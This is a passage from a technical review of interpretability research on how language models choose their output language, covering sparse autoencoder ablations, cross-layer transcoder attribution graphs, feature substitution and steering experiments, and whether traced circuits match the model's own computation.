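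For French, the control should be features that are about as active on French text as the French features are, but equally active in other languages. The SAE-LAPE study comes closest to this, because it also suppressed the features common to all 15 languages, at the same strength as the language features. Perplexity rose by 2% to 8% in every language, and no single language stood out. The method is therefore unlikely to single out one language regardless of which features are suppressed. But the study didn't match the two groups of features in number or activity, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable.

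### Predicting French and choosing French

Even a perfectly controlled rise in loss on French text would show only that the features help the model predict French. Whether they make it choose French is a different matter, because loss combines the choice of language with the choice of word. After *Le contraire de 'petit' est*, the probability of *grand* is

$$P(\textit{grand}) = P(\text{French}) \times P(\textit{grand} \mid \text{French})$$

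The first factor is the total probability of all French tokens, and the second is the share of that probability that goes to *grand*. (Tokens that belong to several languages make the split approximate.) Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log P(\textit{grand}) = -\log P(\text{French}) \;-\; \log P(\textit{grand} \mid \text{French})$$

An ablation can increase either term. Here are two invented examples:

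| | P(French) | P(*grand*, given French) | P(*grand*) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Language choice damaged | 0.475 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 1.66 |
| French competence damaged | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.66 |

The same loss could mean that the model would write another language about half the time, or that it would keep writing French but choose worse words. Deng and colleagues describe their result as a loss of capabilities in one language and also as evidence that the features play a crucial role in controlling generation in that language. The loss figures support the first description but can't establish the second.

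Loss is also a poor guide to how much an ablation affects language choice. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of a French token from 99.9% to 98% at every position and does nothing else. The loss rises by only 0.02, but if the model samples each token according to its probability, the chance of writing 100 French tokens in a row falls from about 90% to 13%. If the model always takes the most probable token, the same ablation might not produce any words in another language.

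The loss tests can't show whether removing a French feature changes the language a model writes in, because they supply the correct French text up to each position, whatever the model predicted. When a model writes freely, an English word it produces becomes part of its input and can make another English word more likely. The tests also can't distinguish a feature that detects French from one that promotes it, because the input and output are both French.

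Researchers could separate the two terms without generating any text. At each token position, they could add up the probability the altered model gives to each language's tokens. They could also compare the logits of *grand*, *big* and *rouge*. If the logit of *big* rises relative to that of *grand* but the logit of *rouge* does not, the ablation has changed the language and kept the meaning.

Free generation with the language features removed would be a more direct test, but none of the three studies reports it. Deng and colleagues, Wong and colleagues and the SAE-LAPE researchers examined the language of generated text only while steering the model towards a language. The closest evidence from removal is therefore Tang and colleagues' work on neurons, where removal impaired both the language of the output and its quality. In a future test that removed French features, fluent English with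 the right content would suggest that those features had controlled the choice of French, while broken French would suggest that the model had lost competence in the language. Fluent French would mean that the features weren't necessary, or that the rest of the model had compensated for their loss.

### Shared features are not always interchangeable

Content can survive a change of language most easily if the model represents it the same way in both languages. Brinkmann and colleagues found features for grammatical concepts that many languages share, which seems to support this. But a feature can be active in French and German and still take values in French that don't work in German.

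In the workshop paper *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this by swapping feature values between languages. They had five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only problems that a model solved in all six. They then replayed a solution in one language and found the SAE features active both there and at the matching position, counted back from the end, in another language's solution to the same problem. They set these features to their values from the other language, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed just before the final answer.

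In Gemma 3 4B, 87% to 96% of the active features were shared by both languages, depending on the layer. Yet swapping the values of these shared features changed the most probable next token in 18% to 63% of cases. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 4% to 6% of active features were shared. In the two Qwen3 models, the share rose from under 16% in the earliest layers tested to between 51% and 62% in the last. The proportion of features that languages share therefore varies greatly between models, at least when measured with these dictionaries.

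Bogdanov and Huang trained a second set of SAEs with an extra objective that rewards similar features for solutions to the same problem. This made the languages look more alike in nearly every layer, but it did not make swaps less disruptive everywhere, which suggests that similar features are not necessarily interchangeable. Disruption per shared feature fell in all 25 Qwen layers, but in only 7 of 17 Llama layers, 7 of 20 in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, and none of 16 in Gemma.

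Even some of the improvements are doubtful, because the measure divides total disruption by the number of features swapped. In layer 17 of the smaller Qwen model, disruption per feature fell from 0.046 to 0.029, but the number of shared features rose from about 19 to 47. Total disruption therefore increased by more than half, and the most probable token changed in 30% of cases, up from 26%.

The swapped values carry some information about the problem. In 25 of 28 comparisons, values from the same problem in another language disturbed the model less than values from a different problem or values shuffled among the features. One of the three exceptions was Gemma with its ordinary SAE, where values from a different problem disturbed the model no more than values from the same one. Gemma's high overlap with this SAE may therefore consist largely of features that are active on any mathematical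 text.

It is less certain that differences between languages cause the disruption. Bogdanov and Huang recorded only one solution per problem and language, so they couldn't test whether swapping values between two differently worded English solutions would also disturb the model. In the main experiment, they also fed the SAEs activations on a different scale from the one used in training. When they matched the scales, the Qwen results remained stable, but the results for layers with little sharing depended more on the choice of scale.

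The experiment matters for tests that switch off French features, switch on German ones and leave the shared features at their French values. If such a test produces a garbled answer, the language features may have worked as intended, and the shared features may have caused the problem. However, the experiment doesn't change language features directly or measure whether any swap changed the output language.

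## How language identity reaches the output, traced and edited with cross-layer transcoders

Two studies have used CLTs to test whether turning on a language's features is enough to make a model write in that language when it would otherwise write in another. Both use attribution graphs to trace how information about the language reaches the output, then replace one language's features with another's. Lindsey and colleagues edited features near the start of Claude 3.5 Haiku, while *Tracing Multilingual Representations* edits features near the end of a much smaller model.

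### The graph for the opposite of "small"

The graphs that Lindsey and colleagues drew for the antonym prompt in English, French and Chinese suggest that the model's languages share a common core, with a separate signal for the language. Anthropic describes the alternative, in which a model could contain a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues used a CLT with 30 million features, about 100 times as many as in the CLTs for the 12-layer models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations*.

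Each prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the model predicts the next word at that position. In the French graph, early features combine the pieces of *contraire* and activate the shared features for opposites. These and the shared features for smallness on *petit* lead to features for largeness at the last position. The largeness features are also largely common to the three languages.

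The language signal takes another route. In the first few layers, again at the last position, some features respond to an opening quotation mark in French text and others to the beginning of a French document. These features activate later ones that promote the French word for "large", so both routes support *grand*. In the full French graph, language cues from other words also carry the signal.

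For the meaning route, the graph shows that smallness and opposites both matter, but not how the model gets from "small" to "large". The features for opposites seem to work mainly by changing which words the attention heads attend to, and the graph can't show that because it keeps attention frozen.

### Editing the operation, the word and the language

If the graphs are right, it should be possible to change the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, or the language, without changing the other two. Lindsey and colleagues tried all three changes. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any edit, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

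| What changes | Features switched off | Features switched on | Position and depth | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Opposites | Synonyms | Last position, middle layers | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| Word | Smallness | Heat | The word for "small", early layers | The opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Language | Language detection, old language | Language detection, new language | Last position, first few layers | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

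The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in the French and Chinese prompts. This is better evidence of a shared core than finding the same features active in several languages, because the rest of the French circuit had to turn a value taken from English into a French word.

Switching the operation from antonym to synonym required unnaturally strong activations. The researchers pushed the antonym features to negative values and set the synonym features to six times their activation on the English synonym prompt. The synonym overtook the antonym at about four times that activation in all three languages. At normal strength, these features therefore did not determine the operation on their own, perhaps because the CLT captures only part of the mechanism. The encoder vectors of the synonym and antonym features point partly in the same direction, and even the most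 opposed pair of decoder vectors is only slightly opposed, so suppressing the antonym features would not have produced a synonym as a side effect.

The language edit is the most relevant to the choice of output language. If researchers replace the French detection features with Chinese ones, the model answers with the Chinese word for "large", even though the prompt still contains the French words *contraire* and *petit*. Here the output follows the edited features rather than the language of the prompt.

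The answer also keeps its meaning. Accidental damage is therefore an unlikely explanation, because very few of the many disturbances that could stop a model from writing *grand* would make it write the right word in one particular other language.

The edit covers only one meaning in three languages and one word of output, so it doesn't show whether the model would stay in the new language for a whole paragraph. This is also one of the study's chosen success cases, so it shows that the model has this kind of mechanism but not how often the model uses it.

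### How much two translations have in common

To check whether shared features are common outside such prompts, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each version of a paragraph and each layer, they recorded every feature active anywhere in the text. Then, for each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one.

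Suppose an English paragraph and its Chinese translation each activate 1,000 features in some layer, 400 of them in both. The overlap is $400/1{,}600$, or 25%. Any two texts would overlap somewhat, because some features activate on almost any text. The researchers therefore also compared paragraphs on unrelated topics. If those shared 160 features, their overlap would be $160/1{,}840$, or about 9%, and only the difference between the two percentages would reflect shared meaning.

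Feature overlap between translations was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. The evidence for language-specific last layers therefore no longer comes mainly from models with 178 million parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese. These pairs don't share an alphabet, so shared spellings are less likely to explain the overlap. But we can't tell from two models whether size is the cause, since they may also differ in other ways.

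### English as a default that other features protect

The three antonym graphs were similar but not symmetrical. The shared features for largeness often had stronger direct connections to *large* or *big* than to the equivalent words in French or Chinese. The French and Chinese outputs depended more on features that promote one word in one language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the model's default output language, even though the middle layers use multilingual features.

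English detection features have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English words for "large". They work mainly by suppressing other features that would otherwise make those words less likely. For example, one English quotation-mark feature has its strongest negative connection to a feature that promotes words for "large" in Romance languages and makes them less likely in other languages, especially English.

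Suppose, for example, that the shared features give *big* a logit of 4 and *grand* a logit of 3, and that a fully active Romance feature adds 2 to *grand* and subtracts 2 from *big*.

| Situation | Romance feature | *big* | *grand* |
|---|---|---|---|
| French prompt | Fully active | 2 | 5 |
| English prompt | Suppressed | 4 | 3 |
| English prompt, English detection features removed | Half active | 3 | 4 |

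The last row is based on the assumption that something else in the English prompt weakly activates the Romance feature and that the English features normally suppress it. Without the English features, the model would then answer in French, even though English is its default.

This complicates the test of switching off the features for the prompt's language to see whether the model falls back on English. On an English prompt, the model could answer in French, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that English is not the default. Switching off the language features for every language at once would avoid the problem. In the example, *big* would then score highest, by 4 to 3.

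*Tracing Multilingual Representations* looked for a similar advantage for English in its own models and found none. For each feature that contributed to a correct answer, the researchers ranked all tokens by how well their vectors in the output matrix matched the feature's decoder vector. They then checked the ranks of the correct word in the prompt's language and its English equivalent. Both ranks followed similar patterns across the layers in all the training mixtures, even when 90% of the text was English.

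This doesn't necessarily contradict the Haiku result, because the comparison averages over all the features that contribute to an answer. If shared features favour English words and French features favour French ones, the two could cancel out. Separating the shared features from the language-specific ones would show whether the small models really lack a preference for English.

### The "four seasons" graph

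To study the late language features, *Tracing Multilingual Representations* uses the 12-layer model trained on equal shares of its five languages. The English prompt is *Autumn, Winter, Fall, and Spring are the four*, which names autumn twice and omits summer but should still continue with *seasons*. The paper compares this prompt's graph with those for the French and German versions, which should continue with *saisons* and *Jahreszeiten*.

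All three graphs run from language-specific features through shared ones and back to language-specific ones. In the last layers, each graph has a small cluster of the very frequent features for its own language, such as French or German. These features make the model more likely to output tokens of that language. Some of them become more active towards the end of a sequence, as we would expect if the language becomes clearer with every word.

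The researchers pruned these graphs at 50%, a much stricter setting than their usual 80% for nodes. Language features that remain after this pruning must be among the most influential nodes for that prompt, though we can't tell from the ranking alone whether they promote or suppress the next token.

The late features get their input from early features and directly from the token embeddings. According to the paper, they linearly read out the language from the early layers. Part of this claim follows from the method, since every connection in an attribution graph is linear. The sources of the large contributions are more informative. If these come straight from early layers, language information can bypass the shared middle layers, which then don't have to store it along with the meaning. A stricter test of linearity would fit one fixed set of weights on some texts and check whether it predicts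 the late features' activity on others.

In the seasons prompts, the input and output are in the same language. The paper also has graphs for translation prompts on Llama-3.2-1B, such as *English: Flower, Arabic:*, where the model should answer in Arabic although the prompt contains no Arabic words. These graphs have the same three stages. An Arabic feature in the last layers can't be a response to Arabic words in the prompt, which supports the idea that late features represent the language to be written. Replacing the Arabic features with French ones in these translation prompts would test that idea directly.

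### Replacing the late features

To turn an English continuation into a French one, the substitution works as follows:

1. Run the model on the English prompt and find the English language features in the last layers.
2. Run it on the French translation of the prompt and record how active the French language features are.
3. Run the English prompt again, this time setting the late English features to zero.
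4. In the same run, add the French features at the values from step 2, and see how the ranking of possible next tokens changes.

The edit substantially improves the rank of the target-language word, but the model usually doesn't give the fully correct prediction without further edits or a search for a suitable strength.

A token's rank can improve greatly without changing the output. In the models' vocabulary of 119,547 tokens, *saisons* could rise from 10,000th place to 10th, but a model that always picks the most probable token would still write something else.

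An example with invented logits shows why the strength of the French features matters. Suppose the candidate tokens are *seasons*, *saisons* and the common French word *de* ("of"), and that with the English features off, the rest of the model gives them logits of 6, 4 and 0. *Seasons* still leads because the early layers still process English words. At their recorded values, the French features add 1.5 to *saisons* and 3 to *de*, because *de* is far more common in French text.

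| Strength of the French features | *seasons* | *saisons* | *de* | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | 4 | 0 | *seasons* |
| As recorded | 6 | 5.5 | 3 | *seasons* |
| Doubled | 6 | 7 | 6 | *saisons* |
| Four times | 6 | 10 | 12 | *de* |

At the recorded strength, the edit nearly works. Doubling the strength gives the right word, and doubling it again gives French with the wrong meaning. If we only looked for *saisons*, we would count the last case as a failure, although the language did change.

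Even a successful late edit is weaker evidence about the model's mechanism than the early edit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a last-layer feature's decoder vector points towards French tokens, adding that vector will raise their logits almost automatically. An early language feature can change the output only if later layers respond to it, so a successful early edit is also evidence that they do.

The difference in location might also explain why the Haiku edit gave the right word while the late substitution often does not. After an early edit, the model can activate its own features for particular words in the new language, while a late edit has to include everything needed to produce the word. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is also far more capable than the small models and has a much larger CLT, and the published example is a selected success. Trying an early edit on the small models, which are public,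 would help separate these explanations.

### Whether the switch is reliable

*Tracing Multilingual Representations* concludes that editing these features can "reliably" shift the output language. Its description of the results is more cautious, reporting that a correct prediction usually takes additional work. The paper gives examples but no success rate over a large set of prompts. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that these edits can shift the output language in the examples tested, often after tuning.

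The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states the claim more strongly, describing the edits as reliably forcing a response in another language "regardless of the language of the input prompt". The substitution concerns only the next token after a short prompt. To support the survey's claim, tests would have to show that the model stays in the new language for many tokens, across many combinations of languages.

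The paper's other edits give an idea of how much tuning can be involved. With the prompt *The opposite of "men" is*, some of its models repeat *men* instead of answering *women*. In Arabic, the graph for the model trained on 90% English lacks a cluster of features for men and women that most other languages have. Adding this cluster gives the correct Arabic answer. For edits of this kind, the researchers add the vector

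$$v_{\text{int}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(f_i)$$

to the residual stream, where $v(f_i)$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ in the cluster and $\alpha$ is the strength. They searched from 1 to 30 for the features that lead to *women* and from −30 to −1 for those that copy *men*. In every failed example they tried, some combination gave the right answer.

Trying every pair of whole numbers in those ranges would mean 900 possible edits for one prompt. Success with the best of these edits shows that a working strength exists for that prompt, but not that any one setting works across prompts. The successes are still informative, because neighbouring strengths have similar effects and a random disturbance is unlikely to produce one particular word out of 119,547. These strengths can't be compared with the factor of six in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because that factor multiplies a feature's recorded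 activation, while $\alpha$ multiplies decoder vectors regardless of activation.

The men-and-women edit complements the substitution because it changes the meaning but not the language. A success rate can count failures that the language features didn't cause, as another task shows. The model trained on equal shares failed to complete *Football, cycling, baseball are all* in Arabic, even with a normal Arabic prompt, until the researchers strengthened a cluster that promotes sports. If they had switched the English version of that prompt to Arabic and got a wrong answer, the Arabic language features might not have been at fault.

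A fair test would therefore use only prompts that the model completes correctly in both languages. Researchers would choose one strength using some of the prompts, keep it fixed for the rest, and report how often the next token is in the target language and how often it is also the right word. They would also need to run the same search with equally strong features unrelated to language.

### When Arabic features are pushed too far

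An informal forum post, mainly about how Gemma 2 2B recognises famous people, gives a reason to include that control. It uses per-layer transcoders with circuit-tracer. The author took features that were active on an Arabic sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, but not on the same sentence about an invented athlete, and switched them on in the second sentence.

| Strength | Probability of the Arabic word for "ball" | Most probable token |
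|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.7% | "ball", in Arabic |
| 1× | 28.0% | "ball", in Arabic |
| 2× | 5.2% | "against", in Arabic |
| 3× | 0.7% | *gegen*, German for "against" |

At three to five times the normal strength, the likely tokens also included Dutch, Spanish, Polish and Romanian words for "for" or "against", along with some Arabic words and the English *the*. The post suggests that the Arabic features are entangled with the model's representations of other non-English languages. In the equivalent English experiment, the most probable token at five and ten times the normal strength was still an English word, *course*.

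This is an anecdote about a few prompts, and the features were chosen for a person rather than a language. Adding any strong enough vector might have the same effect, and the post doesn't report boosting random features in Arabic to check. It does include a random control for removal in English. Removing all 4,697 features specific to Jordan lowered the probability of *basketball* by about 30 percentage points, and removing the same number of random features lowered it by 29 on average. Most of the effect of removing so many features therefore seems to be general disruption.

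A model can stop writing in a language even when no one has edited its language features. The move from "against" in Arabic to "against" in German even looks like a change of language that keeps the meaning. An edit that only makes Arabic disappear is therefore poor evidence of control over the output language, and one that produces the language the researcher chose, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is much better evidence.

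### Repeating the edits on larger models

No published work seems to have repeated either language edit on a larger open model and reported a success rate over many prompts. Anthropic has not released its CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers can't repeat that experiment exactly. The late substitution comes from a project whose largest model has about a billion parameters.

The tools for a similar experiment are available. The circuit-tracer documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, includes a tutorial that replicates some of the findings of Lindsey and colleagues and can run on a free GPU. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* offers transcoders and CLTs for Google's Gemma 3 models, including per-layer transcoders for versions with up to 27 billion parameters. An edit that uses per-layer transcoders may have to include near-duplicate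 features from several layers to have the same effect as one that uses a CLT.

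## Whether the traced path is the model's own

Researchers edit the language model itself, but they choose those edits using attribution graphs of a substitute model, in which a CLT replaces the MLPs. On a given prompt, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model. It could still compute that output through different steps, and there is reason to expect a CLT to leave out some of the original model's steps.

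### Why a CLT may skip steps

Suppose one layer of a model turns A into B, and a later layer turns B into C. A CLT can represent each step with its own feature, or it can use a single early feature that responds to A and writes C directly into the later layer's output. The argument that training favours the single feature goes as follows:

1. Training rewards a CLT for matching every MLP's output with few active features. It doesn't reward the CLT for using the same intermediate steps as the model.
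2. A wide network with one hidden layer can approximate most of what a deep network computes. A CLT's early features can act as such a network, because there are many of them and each can write to every later layer.
3. Once a feature is active, writing to another layer costs much less than activating another feature.
4. If the single early feature reconstructs the outputs about as well as the chain, training will therefore tend to prefer it.

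The third premise follows from the sparsity penalty, which applies tanh to a feature's activation times the combined length of its decoder vectors. Suppose the penalty is $\tanh 1 = 0.76$ for a feature that writes to one layer. Adding a decoder vector of the same length for another layer multiplies the combined length by $\sqrt{2}$ and raises the penalty to $\tanh \sqrt{2} = 0.89$. This adds 0.13, whereas a second active feature would add 0.76.

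The second premise is less certain. A shortcut may need a separate feature for every combination of inputs, and if there are too many combinations, the dictionary will run out of features. The argument therefore shows that training favors skipping steps, not that CLTs always skip them.

A shorter path, such as a direct link from the first French feature to the last, is a fair summary if the middle layers only strengthen the French signal without changing its direction. It becomes misleading when a middle layer turns the signal into something different, which later layers then use.

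### A toy model with a known circuit

An informal post about a one-week research project tested this on a network whose circuit the researchers had built by hand. The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either +1 or −1, and should answer yes only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

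If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and if the values in the other pair differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The second layer's single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, is positive only when the values differ within both pairs.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was active on any input. Four first-layer features each responded to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and four others responded to a pair whose members are equal. Together they wrote the final answer directly into the second layer, like a lookup table. A graph based on this CLT would show the answer coming directly from the inputs, although the real network cannot compute it without its second-layer neuron. Per-layer transcoders recovered the real second step because they must reconstruct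 the second layer's output from that layer's input alone.

A CLT can therefore reconstruct everything perfectly and still show the wrong circuit. We can't infer from the toy network how often this happens in language models, because a lookup table for 16 inputs is tiny, which made the shortcut unusually easy.

### Evidence from real models

The same researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. They also computed graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, using existing dictionaries. With the CLT, nearly all the contributions to the most likely token came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders all layers contributed similar amounts.

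Both results fit the argument, but we would also expect them from a faithful CLT. Merging a chain of duplicate features into its earliest member moves activity towards the early layers even if no real step disappears.

Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, and after *publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or* it predicts *sell*. The per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and these features help to produce *sell*. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and steering them changed *sell* to *selling*. The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose graph suggested pure memorisation. The steering result shows that the model can use the direction these features represent, so the CLT graph probably left out a real part of the computation. But the researchers concede that they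 don't know the true circuit, so they can't rule out that the CLT is right and the per-layer transcoders added a step.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own example about Copenhagen and Denmark. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the model, the CLT misrepresents the mechanism.

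Models can take real shortcuts too, so a direct link in a traced path is not in itself an error. When Gemma 2 2B is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it uses features for Texas, but the joint replication by Lindsey and colleagues also found paths that go straight from Dallas to Austin.

One proposed remedy is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately. Someone who had tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across layers. The tanh may explain why. In the example above, the second vector would then raise the penalty to $\tanh 2 = 0.96$, an increase of 0.20 instead of 0.13, which is still far less than the penalty for a new feature. Letting features write only to the next few layers would prevent the longest jumps.

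### What this means for the late language features

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* claims that language features in the last layers read the language directly from early features and token embeddings. The argument puts this kind of link in doubt.

Suppose a feature in layer 1 detects French words, and a middle layer combines this with other information, such as whether the prompt asks for a translation, to produce a second signal that means "write French". The late features read this second signal. In ordinary French text, the two signals occur on the same tokens, so a CLT trained on such text could let the layer-1 feature write the second signal directly, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The graph would then show language detection feeding directly into language output, without the middle layer's step.

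In a translation prompt, the two signals differ, so the merged feature's output would be wrong and the error terms would have to correct it. Large contributions from error terms to the late Arabic features in *English: Flower, Arabic:* would therefore be a warning sign that the traced path may not be the model's own.

This problem affects the edges from token embeddings less, because an embedding is part of the real residual stream and its edge to a late feature doesn't involve any other feature's decoder vectors. If these edges were large on their own, they would support the paper's claim better than the edges from early features do.

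The result of the substitution experiment holds even if the traced path is wrong. Switching off the late English features and switching on the French ones changes the ranking of French words in the model itself, whatever normally activates those features. The experiment is evidence about how the late features can affect the output, but not about where their input comes from.

### The quality of the multilingual dictionaries

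The researchers stopped training their CLTs when about 10 features were active and the reconstruction explained more than 70% of the variance in the MLP outputs. If the 10 is per layer, a 12-layer model has about 120 active features per token, similar to the average of 88 in Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for their 18-layer model. If it covers all layers, the dictionaries are much sparser. A low limit makes a CLT more likely to skip intermediate steps, because each step requires another active feature. Lindsey and colleagues recommend training with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

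With an explained variance of just over 70%, the CLT may miss nearly 30% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs. By comparison, the reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Explained variance also doesn't show which part is missing. A small signal that determines whether the output is in French or English could be in that part without affecting the total much.

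The graphs have replacement scores between 0.75 and 0.8. This score is the share of all influence on the output that originates in input tokens rather than error terms. A fifth to a quarter of the influence in these graphs therefore starts at error terms, where tracing has to stop.

A high replacement score doesn't show that the path is right, and skipping steps can even raise it. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Yet the share of the nodes' inputs that came from features or tokens, weighted by each node's importance, was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length could explain the gap, because each step loses about a fifth of the influence to error terms. With the average path lengths from their capital-city analogy, the expected scores are

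$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

The path lengths and scores come from different prompts, so their close match may be partly luck. But a cross-layer transcoder that skips a real step in the model's computation also skips the error terms along the way, which improves its score.

Matching the model's output also doesn't show that a traced path is the model's own, because two dictionaries can preserve a model's behaviour equally well while implying different paths through it. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the MLPs of an image model with either CLTs or per-layer transcoders, and the model classified images about equally well in both cases.

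The last two limits concern what the dictionaries could learn. The CLTs were trained on 16-token contexts, although the 12-layer models accept up to 1,024 tokens. An instruction to answer in French may come hundreds of tokens before the answer, and features for such distant cues would be missing or poorly trained. The translation graphs, where the output language differs from the language of most of the prompt, come from the smaller Llama dictionary. It has only about four features for each dimension of the residual stream, compared with 32 in the others.

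### What frozen attention hides

Suppose a prompt contains one English word and one French word, and an attention head brings language information from them to the last position. Each word carries a signal of strength 2 for its own language. If the head gives the French word a weight of 0.8 and the English word 0.2, the last position receives 1.6 for French and 0.4 for English. The graph correctly shows that the French signal came from the French word. But the French signal is stronger only because of the attention weights, which the graph treats as fixed and does not explain.

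This gap matters most when the language cues in a prompt conflict, as in translation requests, quotations or instructions to answer in another language. The output language could then depend on which words the attention heads attend to. The gap matters less in a prompt entirely in French, because almost any word the model attends to indicates French.

Tracing attention is harder than tracing MLPs because an attention score depends on two positions. With 100 active features at each position, 10,000 pairs of features could have raised or lowered the score.

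### Evidence in favour of the graphs

In the toy model, the CLT used a shortcut even though it matched the output of both layers and the error terms were zero. So defending CLTs on the grounds that they have to match every layer's output, and that the error terms show how much they miss, doesn't rule out this kind of shortcut.

Interventions are better evidence that the traced path is the model's own. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are far from arbitrary.

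They also compared how the original model and the local replacement model responded to the same disturbances. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the two models diverged considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders matched the direction of the changes about as well as CLTs did. These predictions are therefore least reliable for a link from the first layers to the last, which spans nearly the whole network. Removing the early feature and measuring the late one wouldn't show whether the original model uses the link, because a direct link passes that test almost automatically.

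The link from an early French feature may be real even if removing that feature changes nothing. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing a single CLT feature usually has no effect, and it attributes this to redundancy. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect.

Another check is to apply a CLT to a mechanism that researchers already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with GPT-2 and the prompt *The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17*, which the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

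The CLT found relevant features without the many interventions of the original study, and some of them promote and suppress years in a broadly similar way. But there were differences:

- The feature with the strongest link to one of the likely answers promotes large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. It can promote 62 even when the war began in 1790.
- Other features work only in a narrow range. One contributes only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11.
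- One influential feature promotes even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use here.

The narrow features resemble entries in a lookup table, as in the toy model. Lindsey and colleagues think this specificity probably comes from how sparse transcoders are trained. However, Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt, and a larger set might have given clearer results. Goodfire also looked only at features at the last position and didn't intervene on them. The study is therefore good evidence that CLTs find features relevant to a task, but it hardly tests whether the links between features match the model's own.

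### An experiment that could decide

The 12-layer multilingual models are public, so researchers could train per-layer transcoders on them, with 12 decoder matrices instead of the CLT's 78, and redraw the same language graphs. If the new graphs also linked early French features directly to late ones, the claim would be much more credible. If they showed a chain through the middle layers, researchers would still have to check whether the chain was real, because per-layer transcoders can be wrong too.

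An edit at the middle layers could test whether the traced path is the model's own. On a French prompt, researchers would give each middle MLP a copy of the residual stream with the early French signal set to its usual value for English text. They would leave the residual stream itself unchanged, so the late layers could still read the early signal directly. They would then strengthen the early French signal just before the late layers and check whether the late French features recover.

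| What the middle MLPs do with the French signal | Late French features after the edit | Effect of strengthening the early signal |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | Barely change | No recovery needed |
| Amplify it | Weaken | They recover |
| Turn it into a different signal | Weaken or switch off | They don't recover |

The first result would confirm the direct link, and the second would make that link a reasonable summary. The third would mean the CLT graph leaves out a real step. In that case, restoring the middle features that the per-layer transcoders found should bring back the late French features.

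Researchers should also run this test on translation prompts, because ordinary French text may not involve a separate decision about the output language. Running it with and without frozen attention would show how much of the effect depends on where the heads attend.

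## Steering the output language with features

Researchers can test what a language feature does without knowing what normally activates it. They write the feature's direction into the residual stream at successive tokens and see which language the model produces. The edits based on attribution graphs changed a single word, but steering experiments usually let the model write a sentence or more, so they also show whether the model stays in the new language and whether the text still makes sense.

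### From a feature to a steering vector

To steer with a feature, researchers multiply its decoder vector $d$ by a strength $\alpha$ and add the result to the residual stream $x$ at a chosen layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d$$

All later layers then receive $x'$ instead of $x$. Suppose a French feature has an average activation of 40 on French text and 0 on English text. At a strength of 40, the added vector is as large as the feature's usual contribution on French text. At 10, the model may keep writing English, because steering usually leaves the English features on, whereas the substitution experiments with CLTs turn them off. At 400, the later layers receive an input unlike any in training, and the output may be nonsense.

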